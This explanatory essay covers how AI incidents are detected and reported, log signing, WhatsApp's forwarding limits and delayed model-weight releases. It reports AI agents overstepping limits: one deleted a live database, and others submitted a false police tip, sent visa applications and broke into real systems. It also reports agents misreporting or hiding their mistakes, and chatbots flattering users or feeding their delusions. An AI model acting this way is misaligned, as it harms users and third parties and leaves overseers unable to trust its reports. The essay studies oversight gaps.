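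When a chatbot feeds a user's delusion, the user witnesses it but thinks nothing is wrong. A man who has spent three weeks hearing from a chatbot that he has discovered a new physics will probably rate the conversation highly. His wife may notice that he has stopped sleeping, but she doesn't see the chat and may not connect the two. Reports in these cases tend to come late, from relatives or from users who have recovered.

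A provider that can read conversations can look for problems without waiting for reports. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated from its own traffic that 0.07 percent of the people using ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users. The estimate is shaky because even a small error rate can greatly distort a count of something this rare, but no system of complaints could have produced it.

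Even a willing user can't report a mistake they don't know about because the agent hid it. On its alignment blog, Anthropic describes case studies in which agents altered records or hid a change to a program's code. Sometimes the damage is too large to hide. In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin wrote on X that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted his live database during a freeze on changes, then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore it. Replit's chief executive apologized and announced new protections within days.

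Lemkin was experienced, watching closely and had a large audience. If the agent had quietly weakened a test instead, the fault might have surfaced months later and looked like an ordinary bug. Users' reports therefore skew toward spectacular failures. A deployer can partly correct this skew by comparing the agent's account of its work with the record of which files changed. The comparison can expose a false account even if nobody reads the conversation, but someone has to set it up in advance.

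### The false tip in Philadelphia

When an agent acts on a stranger's website, the stranger can witness its behavior from outside the conversation. An incident in Philadelphia in 2026 shows how relying on such witnesses can go wrong, even though they might seem the most promising source of reports because they have no stake in keeping quiet.

Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected web pages, including one on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The instructions barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out sending forms, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, the model filled in the site's tip form. It wrote, "I recall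 seeing someone matching the description," named the street given on the page, and asked the police to get in touch.

The tip was marked as spam, and no homicide investigator received it. Anthropic discovered the incident 72 days later, on September 28, and told the police on October 7. The police called the delay "unacceptable". They learned of the tip only when Anthropic contacted them, and then found it in the site's records, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026).

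The police had the complete text for eleven weeks and had good reason to object to it. But to report it to the provider, they would have needed to know that an AI model had written it and which company to contact. A false tip from an AI model looks much like one written by a person. The spam filter kept detectives from wasting time on the tip, but it also put the only outside evidence where nobody would look at it.

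The same search for unintended behavior turned up other cases. In one, a test model sent 20 visa applications to the US State Department through its public form, one in May and 19 in August, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The department processed none of them, and Anthropic notified it in October. Anthropic says in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that the cases of this kind it has found had minimal real-world impact.

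These incidents all happened during Anthropic's own testing and internal use, where it had the transcripts. They are evidence about how well outsiders do as witnesses, but not about sealed deployments, where the provider would have no transcripts to search. They may also make outsiders look like worse witnesses than they are, because a company searching its own records is bound to find things that nobody else had complained about.

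Searching records can also miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns four occasions when Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during security tests that were mistakenly connected to the internet. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them. Anthropic found the fourth, from January 2026, only in August, in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed these and found no further incident as serious. A provider that has kept its records can search them again after a mistake like this, but the police department had only one form submission and no reason to reopen it.

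### Where reports go now

The simplest channel is the thumbs-down button under a chatbot's answer, which typically sends the provider a copy of the conversation. Because the user chooses to share it, this can work even when the provider can't otherwise read chats, as with the report button in Meta's Incognito Chat. In a private deployment, the same button would send the complaint to the deployer, who might not pass it on to the provider.

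Companies publish little about how many of these reports they get, but one episode suggests that users are much better at spotting a sudden change that affects everyone than a slow one that affects only them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had begun training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers, and that this had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The people in the delusion case would have rated such answers thumbs-up. But many users noticed the change and complained publicly, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within three days.

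Public databases collect cases that have already attracted attention. The best known is the AI Incident Database, launched in 2020 by the nonprofit Partnership on AI. Anyone can submit an incident, and editors decide whether to include it, mostly based on news stories. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents for 2024, up 56 percent from the year before. The count alone doesn't show whether AI caused more harm, more people used it or more journalists wrote about it. The database is useful for learning what kinds of things go wrong, but not how often they do. It will also contain very little about AI running on a bank's internal servers unless someone at the bank talks to a reporter.

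Professionals have noticed the lack of a better system. Rao and colleagues list poor sharing of incident information among the obstacles to every kind of AI monitoring, and they record repeated requests for guidance on monitoring incidents. They leave open how to monitor incidents without putting too much of the burden on users.

Flaw disclosure relies on outside researchers rather than users. In software security, a researcher who finds a hole usually tells the company privately, gives it time to produce a fix and then publishes. Shayne Longpre and colleagues argue in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) that AI needs an equivalent, because its systems for reporting flaws lag far behind those in software security. They propose a standard report form and rules of conduct for researchers. They want companies to accept reports about a broad range of flaws, not just security holes, and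 to promise not to take legal action against people who test models in good faith. They also propose a body to pass reports to everyone affected, since a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's.

Outside researchers can help find flaws in models that run where the provider can't observe them. They can download an open-weight model, or buy access to a hosted one, and test it without reading anybody's conversations. A flaw in the public copy is probably also in the copy on a closed network, unless the deployer has retrained that copy. But researchers can't learn from these tests how often the flaw hurts anyone in practice, or find faults that depend on a deployer's own instructions, data and tools, which they don't have.

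Users can also donate entire conversations to researchers. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Jared Moore and colleagues collected chat logs from 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Many of these people belonged to a support group, and others came from cases that the press had covered. The logs contained 391,562 messages. The researchers developed 28 codes for message content and applied them to the whole collection. About 15.5 percent of the users' messages showed delusional thinking, and the chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2 percent of theirs. Claims of sentience and declarations of romantic interest were much more common in longer conversations.

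A thumbs-down on a single answer would not reveal that pattern. But the 19 donors had all concluded that something had gone wrong, and a person who is still convinced by the chatbot is unlikely to join a support group or send in the logs. The percentages describe conversations that went badly and cannot be used to estimate how many conversations go badly. OpenAI's rough figure is an attempt to estimate that number.

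### The deployer can read what the provider cannot

In a private deployment, the deployer can usually keep prompts, answers and a record of what its agents did, so it is probably the party most likely to notice an agent concealing mistakes across a thousand employees' work. The European Union's AI Act builds on this by giving deployers and providers separate duties.

The most detailed duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. A deployer must monitor the system and keep any automatically generated logs under its control for at least six months. If the deployer identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the national authority. An incident is serious if it leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical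 infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The provider must collect and analyze information about how its system performs in use, including information from deployers. It generally has 15 days from learning of a serious incident to report it to the authorities, but 10 if someone has died and two if critical infrastructure is affected.

These duties were due to start in August 2026. An amendment that EU lawmakers agreed on in May 2026 delays them to December 2, 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

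The EU AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The developer of a model that the Act regards as posing systemic risk must track serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Under a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed and Meta has not, developers should also look for incidents in news stories, social media and incident databases, and give users and other companies a way to report them. This is sensible for a developer that can't see its model in use, but the developer still depends on the same incomplete sources as everyone else.

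None of this would have helped much in the four cases above. The Philadelphia tip caused no deaths or disruption, so it probably wouldn't count as a serious incident, and neither would most concealed coding mistakes. A person chatting with a model at home isn't a deployer under the Act, which covers only professional use. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. That exemption covers many of the closed networks where providers see least.

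In the United States, the White House responded to Anthropic's disclosures by announcing that AI companies must report incidents involving their models and repair the damage. It called this "not optional", but Curi and colleagues note that it named no penalties. A developer can report only the incidents it knows about, so the requirement won't produce many reports about private deployments unless deployers must report incidents too.

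Contracts can fill part of the gap. Under a zero-retention contract, the provider's computers still process the customer's text, so a classifier can block an answer, but the provider has no record of the conversation afterwards. If a police department calls eleven weeks later about a strange form submission, only the customer can investigate, and only if it kept its own logs. A workable contract would therefore require the customer to keep logs for a set period and search them when the provider learns of a new jailbreak or fault. The provider could send the search pattern, and the customer could send back a count or a few redacted examples.

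Customers have a reasonable argument against letting the provider keep the logs. In 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve users' conversations, including deleted ones, as possible evidence in a copyright case. OpenAI said the order didn't affect business customers with zero-retention agreements, because it had never stored their conversations.

On a closed government network such as the one that runs Claude Gov, the deployer holds nearly all the information about how the model behaves. Relying on the Department of War to report faults in the model could work well enough, because it wants reliable software. But if the department itself misused the model, it would have to report its own misconduct. Realistically, a report of that misuse would have to come from an inspector general, a court or an employee willing to take a considerable personal risk.

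The administrator of an encrypted group chat is roughly comparable to a deployer. A WhatsApp administrator can read the group's messages as a member, and can delete a message for everyone or remove its sender, without WhatsApp having to see the messages. But an administrator is usually a volunteer with no formal duty to act. In 2022, for example, the High Court of the Indian state of Kerala held that an administrator wasn't liable for objectionable material posted by another member. A deployer has more power and more obligations, and usually more to lose if problems become public. Members of a WhatsApp group can also see the same messages as the administrator, and can report them to WhatsApp if the administrator does nothing. Employees normally see only their own conversations with their company's AI system, so they can't tell whether management is ignoring a pattern of problems.

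### Exposure, fabrication and silence

Any log detailed enough to reveal a concealed mistake will also reveal a lot about the people who used the system. An employee may have asked it about a medical condition or how to handle a difficult manager, or pasted in a customer's letter. The AI Act requires employers to tell workers before using a high-risk system on them, but notice does not by itself give workers a real choice. Heavy monitoring can also backfire, since it gives staff another reason to switch to personal accounts.

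Deployers can reduce the exposure considerably. They can restrict who reads the logs, delete them on schedule and open a conversation only after a complaint or an automatic alert. When they report a fault to the provider, they can cut the example down to the shortest prompt that still triggers it. A law firm could replace its client's contract with an invented one and check that the model still misquotes the termination clause. This also addresses most concerns about trade secrets. It works less well for an agent that went wrong over six hours inside a company's own systems, because the details that caused the failure may be confidential.

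When Anthropic published its account of the incidents, it withheld the names of the organizations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Withholding them is defensible, but it means outsiders have to take most of the company's account on trust.

Open reporting channels also attract false and worthless reports, such as the Philadelphia tip, which an AI fabricated. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the widely used program curl, wrote in July 2025 that only about 5 percent of the security reports the project received that year had identified a genuine vulnerability, while about 20 percent looked like worthless AI-generated text. He ended cash rewards for reports in January 2026. A public hotline for AI incidents would face the same problem, and would also receive complaints from competitors and from people who had coaxed a model into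 saying something outrageous.

The hardest problem to fix is that deployers may not report incidents. A hospital whose agent altered a patient's record can expect an investigation, a lawsuit and bad press if it reports the incident, and may well face no consequences if it doesn't. A legal duty to report helps only when somebody could find out that the hospital broke it. One partial answer comes from aviation in the United States, where pilots and other workers can report their own mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, which has no power to punish them. If they file within 10 days, the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations. A similar arrangement might persuade deployers to report accidents with AI, but it would do little about deliberate misuse, which the aviation system also excludes.

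### Checking that a reported exchange happened

When a provider receives a transcript from a setting it can't observe, how much it matters whether the transcript is real depends on the accusation. If someone reports that a model gives dangerous advice about mixing medicines, the provider can try the prompt itself. If the model gives the advice again, the fault exists even if the reporter invented the transcript. Authenticity matters more if someone accuses a named colleague of asking for malware, because rerunning the prompt can't show who typed it.

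To rerun an exchange, the provider needs the same version of the model and all the input it received, including the deployer's standing instructions and any documents or search results. Even then, the answer may differ, because a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. If a fault appears in 1 percent of answers, the provider has a 98 percent chance of not seeing it in two reruns and a 37 percent chance of not seeing it in 100 (0.99^100). It needs about 300 reruns to bring that chance below 5 percent.

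Even with random word choice turned off, a model can give different answers to the same question. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines Lab put one question to an open-weight model 1,000 times with the randomness off and got 80 different answers. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch can slightly change how numbers are rounded, which occasionally changes the word the model picks. When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size made no difference, all 1,000 answers matched. A deployer that used this kind of software and recorded its settings could let an investigator reproduce an answer exactly.

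If there is no exact match, the provider can feed the reported answer back through the model and check how probable each word was. A sentence the model would almost never produce suggests that someone edited the transcript. This can expose a clumsy forgery, but it can't show that the model gave a plausible answer. It also fails if the reporter hides part of the prompt, such as an instruction to play a villain. Reports about agents are harder to check. For example, the provider can't rerun the deletion of a database without a copy from before the deletion.

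A signed log gives stronger evidence. Each time the model answers, the server computes a digital signature over the prompt, the answer, the time and the version of the model, and stores it with the record. Anyone with the matching public key can later confirm that nobody has altered the record since. To make deletions visible, each entry can also include a hash, or short fingerprint, of the entry before it:

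hash of entry n = H(hash of entry n − 1, contents of entry n)

Removing the fortieth entry would then break the link between the thirty-ninth and the forty-first. Somebody could still cut off the end of the log, or rebuild and re-sign the whole log. To guard against this, the deployer can regularly send the latest hash to an outside party. The outside party learns nothing about the conversations, but can later check whether a log it receives is the one that existed when the hash was sent.

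Signing logs reduces privacy, because anyone who steals a signed log can prove that it is genuine. Message franking limits this problem by letting only the service verify a report, and an AI system could do the same. A more basic problem in a private deployment is that the deployer runs the server and holds the signing key. An honest hospital can use a signed log to show that a complaint is true, but the log would look just as valid if a dishonest hospital had run the model a second time with logging turned off.

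## Limits on forwarding messages

Reports and logs help only when somebody notices a problem and acts on it. A messaging service can also slow the spread of all messages, harmful or not, without waiting for a complaint. WhatsApp does this by limiting how many chats a user can forward a message to at once. This is a friction limit, a rule or design that makes an action slower or harder without forbidding it or reading any content.

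### How the app counts forwards

Every WhatsApp message carries a hidden number, which the app raises by one each time somebody forwards the message. The number doesn't record who wrote the message or who sent it previously, according to WABetaInfo's *How forwarding works on WhatsApp*. When a user taps "forward", their phone checks the number and sets how many chats they can choose, so the server only has to deliver the message.

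Each copy has its own count of the forwards that led to it, not of how many other copies exist. If a woman forwards a new photograph to five chats, she creates five copies, each with a count of one. If one person in each chat then forwards it to five more, there are 25 copies with a count of two. When a copy's count reaches five, the app marks it with a double arrow and applies a stricter limit.

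A message can therefore reach many chats before the stricter limit applies to it. If one person in each chat forwarded the photograph to five new chats, it would enter 3,905 chats in the first five rounds.

### From 256 chats to one

Until July 2018, WhatsApp users could forward a message to as many as 256 people at once, according to MIT Technology Review's *WhatsApp is limiting message forwarding to combat coronavirus misinformation* (2020). WhatsApp began to tighten the limit after a series of mob lynchings in India linked to messages in WhatsApp groups. It tested a limit of 20 chats worldwide and five in India, according to Meyer's *WhatsApp Tackling Fake News by Limiting Your Ability to Forward Messages* (2019). In India, where people forwarded more than anywhere else, it also removed the quick-forward button beside photos and videos, according to WhatsApp's *More changes to forwarding*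 (2018).

In January 2019, WhatsApp extended the five-chat limit to everyone. On April 7, 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, it announced that users could forward messages marked with the double arrow to only one chat at a time.

WhatsApp later tested another restriction, described in iMore's *WhatsApp is limiting how people forward messages to each other*, that stops people from forwarding an already forwarded message to several groups at once. Guiding Tech's *Why Can't I Forward Messages on WhatsApp* gives the resulting rules. A user can forward a new message to up to five chats, whether groups or individuals. A message that arrived as a forward can also go to up to five chats, but only one can be a group. A message labeled "forwarded many times" can go to only one chat.

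All of these limits apply to each use of the forward button, so someone can still send a labeled message to 30 friends but has to forward it 30 times.

### When a message keeps spreading

A short formula shows why the limits might work, and where they probably don't. Let q be the share of readers who forward a message, k the number of chats each of them sends it to, and m the number of people who read it in each chat. On average, each forwarder then produces this many new forwarders:

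R = q × k × m

Each round of forwarding tends to be larger than the last if R is above 1, and the message dies out if R is below 1. The table uses made-up numbers for illustration. It assumes that 5 percent of readers forward the message (q = 0.05) and that everyone who forwards it uses the full limit.

| Limit on chats (k) | Readers per chat (m) | New forwarders per forwarder (R) |
|---|---|---|
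| 20 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 100 | 5 |

With R at 4, one forwarder leads to about a million in the tenth round. With R at 0.2, four forwarders lead to only about one more in total. The limit only has to push R below 1 to have this effect, even if it doesn't stop anyone from forwarding.

But in the last row, a single group of 100 readers produces more new forwarders under the strictest limit than 20 small chats did under the loosest limit in the table. This is also a reason to restrict forwarding to groups in particular. Someone who forwards a message to five groups of 100 produces 25 new forwarders, while someone who forwards it to one such group and four individuals produces 5.2, which is a large reduction but still lets the message spread quickly.

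Most WhatsApp conversations are much smaller than this. Daniels, then a WhatsApp vice president, wrote in *How WhatsApp Is Fighting Misinformation in Brazil* that more than 90 percent of messages in Brazil were between two people and that most groups had about six members. Groups that carry political news can be much larger. *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (Liu, Rahimian and Garimella, 2025) analyzed 5.2 million messages from 5,953 groups in Uttar Pradesh, India, which about 3,500 users had agreed to share. The median group had 104 members. The sample excluded very small and inactive groups, so it doesn't contradict Daniels, but it suggests that the last row of the table is realistic.

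WhatsApp also raised the maximum group size while it tightened the forwarding limits. A group could have up to 256 members in 2019 and 1,500 by November 2026, according to *WhatsApp's group chats can now have up to 1,500 members* (Moon, 2026). If everyone in a full group read a message, a one-chat limit would keep R below 1 only if fewer than about one in 1,500 of them forwarded it. In practice, many members of a group that size will never see the message, which makes the problem less severe.

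The formula assumes that everyone forwards each message as many times as the limit allows. Someone who only forwards messages to his sister won't notice whether the limit is 256 or five. The formula also doesn't account for overlap. People who share a rumor often belong to the same groups, so they send it to people who have already seen it. For both reasons, the effect of a limit is smaller or harder to predict than the table implies.

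### A simulation of public groups

In 2019, Melo, Vieira and colleagues tested the five-chat limit in a simulation, described in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* They joined public political groups around elections in three countries and recorded each group's members. The data covered 414 groups with 17,465 users in Brazil, 5,839 groups with 362,739 users in India, and 217 groups with 8,388 users in Indonesia. They then built a network for each country by linking any two groups that shared a member.

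The simulation uses a model from the study of epidemics. Everyone starts "susceptible", meaning they haven't seen the message. A person becomes "exposed" when the message appears in one of their groups, and "infected" when they decide to share it. The simulation starts with one infected user chosen at random. In each round, infected users may forward the message to some of their groups, up to the limit, which exposes everyone in those groups. Each exposed person then has a certain chance of becoming infected. Melo and colleagues ran the simulation with limits of 5, 20 and 256 groups.

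Lower limits slowed the message down, but it still reached everyone. The size of the delay is unclear because Melo and colleagues describe it in different ways. Their results section says that limits can slow the spread about tenfold, however contagious the message is. Their conclusion says that a low limit can slow it up to a hundredfold compared with a limit of 256. A message that would otherwise reach everyone in a day would take ten days at the first rate and more than three months at the second. For the runs in which users had a 10 percent chance of sharing, they write that limits "slightly diminish" the speed and that 60 rounds are enough to reach the whole network under any of the limits. The hundredfold figure may refer to the most favorable case, but they don't explain this.

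The finding that limits fail to stop a message is also weaker than it sounds, because the basic model assumes that infected users never lose interest and keep sharing forever. Under that assumption, a message in a connected network eventually reaches everyone with any limit above zero, and the limit changes only how long this takes.

A second version is more realistic because the message expires after a set number of rounds. A message that lasted 100 rounds reached more than half of the users, and one that lasted 150 reached nearly all. But Melo and colleagues report this version only for a forwarding limit of five, so readers cannot tell how many more people the message would have reached with a limit of 20 or 256.

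Delaying messages matters because real messages don't last long. About 80 percent of images shared more than once disappeared from the groups within two days. If a limit delays a message for longer than people stay interested in it, fewer people will ever see it. A delay also gives fact-checkers time, since a tipline catches most widely spread images but takes days to answer.

To find out how quickly a message could spread in practice, Melo and colleagues added waiting times from their data. With the limit at five, one version of the Indian simulation exposed 60 percent of users within 200 minutes. In Brazil, about half the users had shared the message after two days, and in Indonesia it took more than two weeks to get to 80 percent. They found more automated, spam-like posting in India, which may explain some of the difference. The time that a limit gives fact-checkers may therefore range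 from a few hours to two weeks, depending on the country.

The structure of the networks helps messages spread quickly. In India, 93 percent of the public groups belonged to one connected cluster, and some users were in more than 300 groups. The shortest route between two groups took about three steps on average. The stricter limit that WhatsApp introduced in 2020 takes effect only after five forwards, so a message could cross much of a network like this before the limit applied. The simulation predates that limit and did not test it.

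One of the researchers, Fabrício Benevenuto, told Poynter they hadn't expected the groups to be so well connected. He also described a case from Brazil in 2019, when the five-chat limit was already in force. After the education minister claimed there were naked people all over university campuses, the circulation of old pictures of nude students rose by 950 percent within 24 hours.

All of these results concern public groups, whose members are mostly strangers. Melo and colleagues describe the results as a lower bound on how far messages can spread, because the rest of WhatsApp is far larger. That is true of the total number of people a message can reach, but probably not of the speed, since family chats with six members will pass a message on more slowly than political groups with 200.

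### WhatsApp's own figures

WhatsApp can observe the effect of its limits on the real network, but it has published only two figures. In its April 2020 announcement, it said total forwards had fallen by 25 percent worldwide after its earlier limits. About two weeks after the one-chat limit took effect, it said the number of "highly forwarded messages" had fallen by 70 percent, according to TNW's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits* (2020).

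Some of the large fall in the second figure follows directly from the rule. If people had been sending these messages to about three chats on average and all switched to one, the number would fall by two thirds even though just as many people were forwarding. The fall is also hard to interpret because forwarding on WhatsApp had surged as the pandemic began, and some of that surge would probably have subsided anyway. WhatsApp didn't publish a comparison with users who had no limit.

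Neither figure shows whether the missing messages were false. The limit applies to all popular messages, most of which seem to be harmless. Liu and colleagues had a professional fact-checker examine messages from late 2023 that were labeled "forwarded many times". The fact-checker classed 1,149 as ordinary content (such as advertisements, religious messages and "good morning" greetings), 401 as misinformation, 116 as propaganda and 111 as hate speech.

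A limit could still reduce false messages more than harmless ones if false messages spread further. Liu and colleagues estimate that harmful messages reach about five times as many people as normal ones, and nearly twice as many as harmless messages that also went viral. The exact ratios are uncertain because they never saw the full path of any message. They assumed that their sample contained about 2 percent of the relevant groups and used a statistical model to estimate the rest. When they varied that assumption, harmful messages still reached more people than harmless ones.

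The figures also leave out people who copied and pasted. A user can save a picture and send it as a new message, which resets the count to zero. WhatsApp would record one forward fewer, even though the picture traveled just as far. *Don't Break the Chain* (Melo, Hoseini and colleagues, 2024) studied about 10 million messages from 1,101 public political groups in Brazil and found that users could easily get around the limits. When WhatsApp had labeled one copy of an item "forwarded many times", 59 percent of the duplicates had no such label. The label and the one-chat limit therefore miss many copies of items that are already viral. The rate of deliberate evasion may be lower than 59 percent, because some of the unlabeled copies had presumably been forwarded only once or twice.

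The figures also don't show whether the fall lasted. WhatsApp announced it when users had had only two weeks to find ways around the new rule, and doesn't seem to have published an update since. The data from Uttar Pradesh, collected between October 2023 and June 2024, give a rough picture of a later period. About 74,000 messages, or around 6 percent of all forwarded messages, had a count of five or more. There is no equivalent figure from before 2020, but the one-chat limit clearly did not eliminate such messages. It also left the other 94 percent of forwards under the looser rules.

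### Seeing fewer false stories without changing beliefs

Even a limit that greatly reduced the spread of false stories might not change what people believe. The best evidence comes from an experiment much more drastic than a forwarding limit. In *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds*, Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues paid WhatsApp users in Brazil to avoid photos, videos and audio on the app for three weeks before the 2022 presidential election. Political rumors on WhatsApp spread mainly through these media. Participants turned off automatic downloads and agreed not to open any media on purpose, and the researchers monitored whether they complied.

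More than 700 people took part. A few days after the election, the researchers showed them four true and four false headlines and asked which they had seen before and which they thought were true. According to VoxDev's *Reducing Exposure To Misinformation*, the people who had avoided media recognized fewer false headlines, by 0.38 standard deviations. They also recognized fewer true ones, but the difference was considerably smaller. On average, they were no better at telling true headlines from false ones, and they were as politically polarized as everyone else.

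The effect varied with how much political content people normally received on WhatsApp. Those who received it several times a day got better at identifying false rumors, while those who rarely received any got worse, perhaps because they had lost one of the few places where they came across political news. These subgroup results come from a fairly small study and could partly be due to chance.

The researchers tried again in 2024 with 2,220 people in Brazil, India and South Africa. Ventura and Tucker (2025), in *Deactivation Experiments*, describe the earlier study as having too few participants to detect small effects reliably. The new study lasted four weeks and included a group that cut its WhatsApp use to a few minutes a day. Participants again saw less misinformation and less news, and again were no better at judging the accuracy of headlines, but they felt happier and less anxious.

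If avoiding nearly all media for a month doesn't change people's beliefs, a rule that makes them forward a video five times instead of once probably won't either, at least in the short run. But the experiments changed what one person saw while that person's friends and relatives went on seeing everything and talking about it. A forwarding limit affects everybody's chats at once, which could matter more if people pick up beliefs from those around them.

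Beliefs before an election may also be the wrong thing to measure. Most voters have formed their political opinions over years, so another false video makes little difference. The rumors about kidnappers in India were dangerous because a group of people in one village believed them on the same afternoon. A delay of a few hours might give the police or a local official time to respond, even if it changed nobody's general views. No one has measured whether the limits prevented attacks provoked by such rumors.

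### Useful messages, revealing counts and modified apps

The most obvious drawback of the limits is that they also slow down useful messages. WhatsApp acknowledged in 2020 that many users forward helpful information, funny videos and prayers, and that people had used the app to organize public support for health workers. The limits have little effect on a health ministry, which can send messages directly to people who ask for them, but they hinder a volunteer who depends on strangers to pass along a list of hospitals that still have oxygen.

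Forwarding limits apply to corrections as well as rumors, but corrections have a small advantage. A new fact-check starts with a forward count of zero, so people can forward it to five chats, while the old rumor it corrects may already be limited to one.

The count also tells recipients that the sender probably didn't write the message and, if it has the double arrow, that several people have passed it on. This is usually useful, but an exact count could help identify someone who leaks a document. An employer who collected several employees' copies of a leaked memo could start by questioning those whose copies had the lowest counts, because they were closest to the source. According to WABetaInfo, WhatsApp used to show the exact number in a message's details but later removed it. The number is still stored on the phone, which let Liu and colleagues sort their donated messages by whether people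 had forwarded them once, twice, three times or four. The count still exposes far less than the tracing that India's rules require, because it doesn't identify anyone.

Modified apps are a more serious weakness. The count and the limit depend on software on the user's phone, so someone who changes that software can reset the count or forward a message to hundreds of chats. In September 2026, WhatsApp was testing a warning about unofficial versions of its web app, according to The News International's *WhatsApp tests AI content labels, unofficial app warnings* (2026). A warning may protect people who installed a fake app by mistake, but it won't deter anyone who installed one to avoid the limits.

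The limits still reduce the damage one modified app can do, because the people who receive its messages mostly use the official app, where the limits apply. To keep a rumor spreading, a campaign has to keep posting it with the forward count reset, or run many accounts. It may not need special software for that. Guiding Tech recommends that ordinary users get around the limit with a broadcast list, a WhatsApp feature that sends one message to many contacts at once.

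So the limits mainly affect people who forward things on impulse, and hardly hinder professionals. The limits are still worthwhile because a campaign relies on thousands of ordinary users to carry its message into private chats. This also means WhatsApp needs nearly everyone to use its own app, but users have little reason to abandon it over a restriction they seldom notice.

Melo and colleagues suggest going further by temporarily disabling forwarding for suspicious users or items, especially during elections. The app can count how many times a video has been forwarded, but to single out a particular false video, it would also have to recognize what the video contains.

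### Why privacy objections were milder

WhatsApp introduced the forwarding limits itself and presented them as a way to keep the service personal, but it went to court to fight India's tracing requirement. It had reason to treat the two differently, because a forwarding limit reveals nothing about a user's messages to the company or the police. The phone checks the count, prevents the user from selecting a sixth chat, and sends no report. If the app makes a mistake, the user has to forward a message twice, whereas a mistaken match in a scanning system could lead to a police inquiry.

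The limit is also hard for a government to turn into a tool for censoring particular opinions, because it only counts forwards and applies equally to every message, regardless of content.

A government facing demonstrations could ask WhatsApp to let people in its country forward a message to only one chat at a time. WhatsApp showed in 2018 that it can set a different limit for one country. The lower limit would keep messages private but make it much harder for people to organize, so the free speech objection to forwarding limits is stronger than the privacy objection.

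## Limits on obtaining and altering AI models

WhatsApp's forwarding limit works because nearly every copy of a message passes through the app. An AI model can spread without the developer's software. Model weights are ordinary files, so anyone with an unrestricted copy can post it on another website or hand it over on a hard drive, and the recipients never deal with the developer.

A restricted download fails if even one approved person leaks the file, just as a tipline can find a rumor from a single report. If a developer approves 100 people and each independently has a 1 percent chance of passing the weights on, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. In 2023, Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for it. About a week after the announcement, someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan.

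Developers can still make a model slower or more expensive to obtain or alter, through measures they take before release, at download, and in training. The size of the largest models also slows some people down. But a capable model stays useful for months, so delay helps mainly if somebody uses the time to prepare.

### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

On August 14, 2026, the Chinese company Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.AI had trained it to find flaws through practice in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In its description of the model, *GLM-5.3*, the company wrote that this ability developed faster than expected. The model scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, slightly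 ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks, it scored 54.4, more than double its predecessor's score but well behind the two American models, which scored 78.0 and 76.5.

Z.AI first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings. Only these partners could use its most sensitive features for exploiting flaws, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Z.AI then offered broader access through its own servers and published the weights on August 28. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, Z.AI's partner in the risk framework, said he knew of no Chinese lab that had previously justified such a delay publicly on safety grounds.

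Z.AI's two-week delay was short. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) finished its assessment of the previous model, GLM-5.2, 22 days after that model's release. Software companies often get 90 days to fix a flaw before the person who found it publishes the details. Z.AI's models had already found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, and two weeks would not have been enough to fix that many. The delay gave selected defenders a head start, but Z.AI announced its length before finishing testing, so the delay doesn't seem to have been a test that the model could easily fail.

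After that, Z.AI could no longer control the model, as it had acknowledged in advance. The model's download page later showed 410,074 downloads in one month and 37 compressed versions.

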